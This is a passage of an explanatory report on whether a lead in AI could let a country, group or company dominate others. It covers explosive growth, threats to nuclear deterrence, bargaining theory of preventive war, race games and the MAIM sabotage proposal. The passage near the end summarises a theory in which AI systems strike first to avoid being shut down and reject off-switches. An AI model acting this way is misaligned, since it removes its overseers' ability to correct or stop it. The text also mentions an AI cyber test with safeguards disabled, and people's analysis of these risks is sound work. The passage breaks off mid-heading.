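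The argument depends on how economies grow. At present, large and small economies can grow at the same percentage rate indefinitely, so their relative sizes stay the same. If AI and robots could do all work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

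where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. An economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Take two blocs that don't trade with each other, with 60% and 40% of world output, and suppose the larger one starts by growing at 10% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
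| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Output can't become infinite in year ten, although the equation implies it will, and Ord's argument about minimum cycle times applies to factories even more than to software. But the conclusion still holds if output grows very fast for a period, doubling every couple of years. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

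Trading partners grow together, so a country growing on its own would need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others combined. The United States has about a quarter, or one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If AI raised the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by the same factor, the United States would have about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

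Cutting off trade would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Forethought imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But a country whose economy was doubling every year would make up that loss in less than two years. It might instead prefer to separate gradually.

The only objection Forethought finds fairly convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because adopting an invention is easier than making one. Physical products such as robots are especially hard to protect because buyers can take them apart.

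Ordinary business would spread the technology as well. Suppose an American AI company can design a much better robot, and Germany has the factories and skilled workers to build it. Both sides gain from a deal, and if the American company refuses, a competitor will accept. The robots end up in Germany, where they build more robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer in the short run.

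Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It considers a bloc more likely to make that effort than a single country, for example if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to leave authoritarian countries behind. This seems right, except that it sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

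A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a few years' lead to take control of the rest would keep its advantage after others caught up in technology. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires industry in space on a scale far beyond anything that exists.

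### Concentration within a country or company

The growth argument also applies within a country or bloc. If 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of the economy, can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could forbid part of its economy to break away.

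A government strong enough to do that might itself fall under the control of a few people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders, resign or talk to journalists. A small group would need far fewer people to cooperate if AI systems that obeyed it did most of this work. Forethought points out that such a group, if it seized power in a coup, could also block the trade that spreads technology, which a democracy with competing companies would find very hard. Concentrating power within a country would therefore make it easier for that country to dominate others.

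A company could try something similar. It would first need to gain a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and using the lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world combined before a competitor caught up.

The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months to grow. If its capital doubled every month, it would finish with $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would finish with only $1.7 trillion. Forethought considers success unlikely but more plausible after a software intelligence explosion, when much better AI might design machines that reproduce faster.

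The company would also need its government to let this happen. Industrial capacity on that scale can be used to make weapons, so the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

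## Could a lead in AI overturn the military balance?

A country that pulled far ahead in AI and industry would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. To dictate terms to them, it would probably have to take away their ability to retaliate.

### The claim

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to achieve complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a small lead in superintelligence could bring such an advantage. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition crushed Iraq's army, one of the world's largest, with technology perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two might give as large an advantage.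 Aschenbrenner thought such a lead would probably be enough even to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. As Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival gains that monopoly.

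In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon's main reply to comparisons with the Aztecs and Iraq is that neither could destroy its attackers' cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker one. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

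This argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. Most countries have neither, and Fearon accepts that AI could help its owner take territory from them. So a leader in AI might dominate much of the world without having a decisive advantage over China, Russia or the United States.

### What a disarming strike would need

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment examined the nuclear question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles.

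Destroying the weapons requires near-perfect success, because a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a one-in-three chance of destroying all 110. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each target. In practice, failures would not be independent, because one decoy design that fooled the attacker's software could save many launchers at once.

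### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that measure how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and from radar satellites that detect wakes. But a country would also have to build the sensors and satellites, as well as an enormous number of underwater drones to follow the submarines it found.

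The weaker side could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. The Modern War Institute suggests that the weaker side could also use drones that imitate a submarine's signature.

Specialists who have studied the technology mostly think submarines will stay hidden. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) found that of the technologies usually discussed, only AI analysis of sonar recordings improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades "highly unlikely". Stefanick (2025) expects new technology to do more to protect submarines than to threaten them. But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, who looked ahead to the 2050s in *Transparent Oceans?*, warn that hiding may become impossible.

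A forecast for the coming decades is less reassuring if AI can do decades of research in a few years. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. Before the last of twelve new American missile submarines made its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. They offer this as an illustration, and the evidence for it is thin. For example, they suggest that better superconductors could make magnetic sensors practical at sea, but report no confirmed breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, a navy would have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across the oceans, where rivals could see them and interfere.

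### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks. If a truck can drive at 60 kilometres an hour and a satellite last saw it an hour ago, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square kilometres. If a satellite sees it every ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 300. (Roads and terrain would make both areas smaller.)

Taking pictures more often requires more satellites, but AI could also make better use of the existing ones. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It could start using software that found launchers in this material as soon as the software was ready, and other countries might not know the software existed. This makes mobile launchers more vulnerable than submarines to a sudden jump in AI ability.

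However, the defences are cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. It can also drive them faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area an attacker must search. In a crisis, the country could also attack the satellites. None of this requires advanced AI, though a government has to know that it needs to act.

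### Missile defence

A missile takes less than half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a defence system has to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound, distinguish the real warheads from decoys, and hit them. AI could help identify the warheads and might design lighter interceptors. But the system would still take years to build, and rivals could spoil the AI's training data by disguising how their decoys behave in tests. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

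Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks AI could change these economics. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the weaker side can add missiles far more cheaply than the leader can stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader would have the advantage. That would require a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile, and the weaker side could still add decoys, which are much cheaper than either.

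A country could also avoid the defences altogether. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Fearon points out that a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance.

### Command systems

A cyberattack on the computers and radio links that carry launch orders might be the fastest of these threats to develop because it would need no factories. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to matter.

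The attacker would have to break into some of the best-protected networks in the world and stay there undetected. It couldn't test its malware on the real target, because discovery might look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Any disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before communications returned.

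Countries can protect themselves by keeping critical systems off outside networks and by using several systems that work differently. They also plan for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may contain orders for the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed Russia's Perimeter system during the Cold War to trigger retaliation if an attack had killed the leadership.

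### Would partial success be enough?

The three methods could work together. Suppose a country has 300 warheads that can reach its enemy. If a first strike destroys 90% of them and missile defences stop half of the rest, 15 still arrive.

Most academic theorists think no leader would accept losing even a few cities to retaliation, so a better first strike changes little. American policy, however, has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could give a state more power to threaten its rivals long before the state could disarm any of them completely.

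Leaders might still hesitate. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located every Chinese weapon when nobody could test it in advance.

Some believers in a decisive advantage would reply that superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of. Nobody can rule this out, but Fearon objects that we can't discuss policy sensibly if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Some limits seem firm even for a superintelligence. For instance, it couldn't predict where a submarine will go next if the captain decides by tossing a coin and tells nobody.

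### Effects that arrive as software

Software capabilities can appear quickly, as tests of AI cyberattacks show. The UK government's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on this network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

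The model had some advantages, since the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test in which the closely related GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but none in the top tier. A nuclear command system would presumably be much harder to attack than a company network. Still, within months OpenAI went from a model that always failed on Zero Energy to one that always succeeded, and any government would need far longer than that to rebuild its command systems. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency said that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

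Encryption is another example. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results from an internal Claude model, including a new attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the US standards, but expected the attack to improve. Three days later the US standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in the standards.

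The same week, US officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption because of separate, unpublished discoveries about current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Outsiders, including rival governments, can't tell how serious the discoveries are unless someone tells them.

Pruet and colleagues had warned in February about losing the time to prepare. A mathematician showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break common encryption, and NIST announced a competition for replacements about twenty years later. If AI finds the next weakness, governments may get much less warning, even though they need years to replace encryption across their systems. A country that could read or forge its rival's messages might also cause a dangerous misunderstanding in a crisis.

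To protect nuclear orders, Fearon suggests adding an old safeguard, printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. No computer can break such a code if the tables stay secret and nobody uses an entry twice. Anthropic's attack also cannot work in practice until somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to run it.

### Factories and organisations

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

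Military experience fits this argument. A brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories make the drones and soldiers learn to fight with them. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on "the assimilation process". A disarming strike is also among the hardest tasks to check, because nobody can practise it and there would be only one real attempt.

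The best reply is that AI could speed up industry too, by doing the engineering, testing and paperwork that make weapons slow and expensive to produce. Pimpale examined the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and administration made up between a half and about two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall twofold or threefold. The tenfold drop that Pimpale predicts would also require much cheaper parts, materials and factory work. Some parts could become much cheaper, because much of their price pays for engineering. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars of hardware.

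AI could therefore shorten military programmes considerably, but the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones would still take years to build in the numbers needed. They would also be visible, so the weaker side would have time to respond.

A software-only intelligence explosion is the greater danger because it could improve hacking and the search for mobile launchers before anyone outside noticed. Winter-Levy expects "windows of vulnerability" whenever AI advances faster than the threatened country adapts. A disarming strike during such a window would probably still be unreliable because the country's submarines would survive, but a frightened government might believe it could work.

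### When belief is enough

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues that leaders' beliefs about an approaching AI advantage matter more for stability than how close it really is. The earlier calculation about striking first shows why. Suppose a government comes to believe that AI has cut its losses from attacking first from 95 to 60, while its losses from being attacked would still be 100. Even if the AI doesn't work, attacking first will look better once the government puts the chance of being attacked above 60%, instead of 95%.

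Countries respond to expected weapons as well as finished ones. Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, even though that defence could not stop a large Russian attack. Pimpale expects fear of AI to make governments build more warheads, rely more on launching before enemy missiles land, and threaten each other's satellites and chip supplies. Some precautions, such as driving launchers faster or letting junior commanders order a launch, would protect a country's weapons but increase the risk of an accident. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that beliefs about AI progress can affect how much risk countries accept when bringing AI into their nuclear forces.

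A government that thinks it will have years to respond can wait, as Pruet and colleagues point out, but one that expects a sudden and decisive loss has a reason to act first.

Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. The Modern War Institute notes that a state unsure whether it has found real launchers or decoys has less reason to risk a first strike. But the same uncertainty may lead its rival to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. The institute advises American officials to tone down claims about AI wonder weapons, because a rival might believe them.

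## Why might a fast shift in power make conflict more likely?

A government that expects to lose power relative to a rival has a reason to act early, but it doesn't have to fight. War destroys things both sides want, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off than fighting would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but nobody can make a growing power keep its word once it is strong enough to demand more.

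### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose states A and B both want a prize worth 100 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs each side 100.

A is stronger today and would win a war with probability 0.6. War now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to A and 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. The total is 800, and the prize is worth 1,000, so peace would save 200. If A got 600 over the ten years and B got 400, both would do better than by fighting.

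Now suppose B is about to acquire a technology that will cut A's chance of winning to 0.1 from next year on. With nine years left, war would then be worth 0.9 × 900 − 100 = 710 to B, so B would concede at most 900 − 710 = 190. Even if A also gets all of this year's 100, it can get at most 290 from peace. War now is worth 500 to A, so A attacks.

B would gladly promise A 600 to prevent the attack, but A knows that next year B will be strong enough to stop paying. Neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. Fearon stresses that A attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once B is stronger, not because it expects B to invade later.

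The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by 0.1 a year for five years, from 0.6 to 0.1, A could get as much as 610 from peace. For example, A could take the whole prize for three years and another 310 over the remaining seven. B could make most of its concessions while A was still strong enough to insist on them, so A would have no reason to attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalized this to the condition that bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising state could secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace would save. In the example, the amount B could secure by fighting rises by 410, from 300 to 710, while peace saves only 200.

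If the shift happens once and lasts, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, Powell's condition gives these thresholds:

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 30% | more than 43 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
| 50% | no fall is large enough |

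The same thresholds apply to first-strike advantages, using the difference between a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if its enemy does, instead of the fall. Powell explains that the two problems are closely related, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

### What makes the problem worse with AI

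Recursive self-improvement could turn one country's slow decline into a sudden one, leaving its rising rival little time to make gradual concessions. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argued that leaders treat a shift's speed as a sign of how far it will go. A fast shift also leaves the declining country less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding with its rival.

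Promises would also be harder to enforce. States that break treaties usually lose trade and military cooperation. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these losses. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain that advantage. The military obstacles in the previous section are good reasons to doubt this, but a rival might still believe it.

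A deal to limit AI could itself shift power. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted tiny islands, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused to give them up partly because they expected him to use them to press for more. A government that gave up chips or paused its research would likewise be weaker in the next negotiation.

Secrecy makes Fearon's other cause of war, private information, more important. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan, but they couldn't use these to win concessions, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims and revealing the plan would have spoiled it. AI developers face the same difficulty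 in proving a lead.

AI is also hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it can't be counted like planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger and both may expect to win a war. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

### What makes it less severe

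Secrecy can also prevent an attack, because a government that doesn't notice a rival's breakthrough won't react to it. Even a government that expects a breakthrough can't be sure how much power it will bring. In the example, suppose A thinks B's technology has only a 50% chance of working. On the best terms B would accept, peace is then worth 515 to A on average, slightly more than war. Attacking would make sense only if A thought the shift was more likely than not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that the United States could reassure its rivals much more easily if they had real doubts about an American breakthrough.

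Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive. If each side lost 250 from war instead of 100, A would expect 350 from fighting and could get up to 440 from peace, so it would not attack. The prospect of losing trade also discourages war. However, these losses mainly deter open war, and a government might still try something less harmful to itself, such as sabotage.

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders with a motive to attack must also decide that attacking is a good idea. China's leaders might decide against it. They could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to use faster. Attacking the country they were copying would be self-defeating. They might also doubt that Washington could control a powerful system built by a private company.

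If rivals can copy the leader's advance, they have less to fear from it, but the leader has a reason to attack before they catch up. Suppose A's chance of winning falls to 0.1 for one year and then returns to 0.6. During that year, B could expect 710 from war and at most 520 from peace, so now B would attack. Mueller also mentions that a state that had developed advanced AI first might strike to keep its rivals from catching up.

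### The historical record

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. In Fearon's example of 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it press Austria-Hungary harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making.

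Yet the German government seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore concludes that fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself. Levy judged more broadly that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war.

Several attacks came just before or after a sudden change in power. Goldstein's list of such changes, taken from Levy, includes the railway across Siberia, which Russia was completing when Japan attacked in 1904, and a Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, the year before Israel invaded. It also includes Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the attack did not lead to a wider war.

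But many power shifts have ended peacefully, and a list of wars can't show how often this happens. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them, and the Soviet Union collapsed without attacking the West. The United States also let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against both. North Korea is a particularly hard case for the theory, because a preventive attack would have stopped it from getting the nuclear weapons that now protect it. The United States probably held back partly because Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, so even a successful strike could have led to many deaths there.

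These cases fit Powell's condition reasonably well, but partly in hindsight, since nobody measured the expected shift in power or the losses a war would cause beforehand. It seems that a fast shift in power makes war more likely, especially when two states are already in a crisis, but that most such shifts don't lead to war. None of the historical shifts happened as fast as an intelligence explosion might.

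### The race as a game

The commitment problem concerns a state that might attack a rival's AI programme. For most governments and companies, the more immediate choice is whether to press ahead with their own programmes. Conitzer analyses this choice as a game between two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement.

A player that starts a process gains a benefit of 1. Each process also does expected damage h to each player, no matter who started it. If the risks add up, two processes do expected damage of 2h to each player. If the risk is fully shared, a second process adds no expected damage. This would happen if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which.

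| Expected damage (h) | Both start | Only you start | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5, risk fully shared | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The numbers show your payoff in each situation. At 0.25 and 0.75, you do better by starting whatever the rival does. At 0.25, both players end up better off than if neither had started. At 0.75, both end up at −0.5 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. At 1.5, starting hurts you more than it helps even if the rival starts, so neither player should start.

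When the risks add up, the type of game changes at h = 0.5 and h = 1. People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma are therefore assuming the danger is moderate. A competitor who thought the danger was greater than the benefit would have no selfish reason to race.

Sharing the risk changes the last result. At 1.5, you should hold back if the rival does, but if the rival starts, you face the danger anyway and may as well take the benefit. Both holding back and both starting are stable outcomes, so the players have a coordination problem. Conitzer compares them to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would stop if the other did, but both might continue because they have always lit candles, even after the shops sell only dangerously large ones.

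### "They will do it anyway"

In Conitzer's game, the common argument that there is no point in holding back because a rival will go ahead regardless works only if your own process adds less danger than benefit. With h at 1.5, that means adding less than two thirds as much danger as the rival's process did. A second company might meet this condition if it used the same methods, but might not if it cut corners to catch up.

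To justify starting, you also need evidence that the rival will start, and the more dangerous the technology is, the stronger that evidence has to be. When the risk is fully shared and h is 1.5, starting gives you −0.5 whatever the rival does, while holding back gives you −1.5 if the rival starts and 0 if it doesn't. Starting is therefore better if you think the probability that the rival will start is above one third. If the expected damage is ten times the benefit, that probability has to be above 90%.

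Such evidence is currently thin. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though many American politicians and executives speak as if it were. Believing that a rival is racing can also help cause a race, because each side's preparations give the other more reason to expect one. A single optimist may also be enough to start a race. A player who thinks h is 0.25 will start regardless, and if the risk is shared, a rival who thinks h is 1.5 then has a reason to follow.

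Fear of domination makes holding back harder. Conitzer assumes that, apart from the shared damage, the other player's success neither helps nor hurts you, but notes that the value could be higher or lower than zero. Suppose being left behind lowers your payoff by an extra 1. With h at 1.5 and risks that add up, you would now get −2.5 if only the rival started and −2 if you both did. Neither player should have started before, but now you have a reason to start if the rival does, even though the damage from AI is the same.

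Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a more complicated version in which one state is ahead and neither is sure of succeeding. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, loosely based on expert surveys, and that pausing carries none. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level, and weakens when winning brings a smaller advantage or success is less certain. In some cases the leader prefers to pause, but the follower still races to overtake it.

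Roussel and colleagues find that a pause can serve both states' interests if they consider losing control of AI bad enough. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their result follows from their assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that a pause removes all the risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also treats the race as a problem of trust, but questions whether any realistic promise between states could change their calculations when they think their survival is at stake.

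### Is the uncertain period the most dangerous?

Rivals find it hardest to trust each other when neither knows the other's capabilities. In the same collection as Mueller, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can reason and plan across many fields. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps thinks faster progress would shorten the equivalent period for AI, provided rivals could track that progress through published test results and the amount of compute in use. AGI might then help governments avoid misunderstandings by predicting how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade.

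Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy, contact between the two militaries and new thinking about deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. Companies in a hurry also cut corners on safety and security. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

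Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait, whereas Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and shortening it further would achieve little.

Better information would prevent some mistakes, but it can't solve the commitment problem, which arises even when both sides know everything. Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. A government that had doubted a rival's AI breakthrough might likewise become more willing to fight once it saw proof. Kreps's proposal combines speed with openness. Most of its benefits come from the openness, but AI companies have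 so far delivered much more of the speed.

### Could people and AI systems go to war?

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining theory to a conflict between humanity and AI systems. The AIs would need goals that conflict with people's, the ability to plan strategically, and roughly as much power as humanity. Even without a government, a large group of cooperating systems or an uprising inside one country could be enough.

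In this conflict, humanity is the declining power. People who expect AI systems to keep improving have a reason to shut them down while they still can. The AIs can foresee this, so they have a reason to act first. The obvious compromises, such as a reliable off-switch or a limit on self-improvement, have the same problem as Finland's islands, because each would change the balance of power in the next dispute.

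The two sides would also find it hard to agree on who would win. Benchmark scores can't be converted into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and many people might refuse to believe that AI could beat them. Limiting the fighting would be difficult too. States at war sometimes spare cities and civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities.

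Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and ruling out recursive self-improvement. Other proposals would give AI systems more to lose from a war, such as property rights, a role in democratic politics, or a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. Some of these could backfire. Property, for example, would give AIs a reason to keep the peace, but also resources they could use in a war.

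Goldstein's theory applies only while humans and AI are fairly evenly matched, since a vastly stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. An intelligence explosion could pass through the evenly matched stage in months, leaving very little time to negotiate.

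## Would the threat of sabotage hold the race in check?

A government that fears a rival's AI breakthrough could sabotage the rival's research without starting a full-scale war. If every government expected this, perhaps none would attempt the breakthrough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

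### The proposal

MAIM is supposed to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. The clearest sign of such an attempt would be an "intelligence recursion", Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI doing all AI research. Rivals would threaten to disable the project before it succeeded, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to arise by default. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it, or destroy them if it lost control, so the rivals have a reason to intervene. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they also have the means, because frontier AI depends on data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, on companies with lax security, and on fragile supply chains.

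Without any rules, governments might attack too early or for the wrong reasons. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues would add:

- a known ladder of responses, from mild to severe, that gives a rival several chances to back down
- talks about which AI projects each side would find intolerable
- data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people
- restraint in fortifying AI projects against sabotage
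- inspections, so that governments needn't rely on spying alone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on MAIM only until rivals can check each other's AI work more reliably. In the meantime, it also recommends keeping AI chips away from terrorists and making more of the chips in the United States. The TIME article that launched the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, urges the US government to state the threat openly and expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

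Deterrence works only under certain conditions, and nuclear deterrence meets them much better than MAIM does.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A line both sides recognise | A missile launch | A gradual handover of research to AI |
| Timely detection | Radar and satellites see the missiles | Most of the evidence is inside a company |
| Ability to do lasting damage | Surviving missiles destroy cities | The project may recover |
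| A believable threat | The victim has little left to lose | The saboteur risks starting a war |
| A reward for restraint | A state that doesn't attack survives | A state that holds back may fall behind |

### A line both sides recognise

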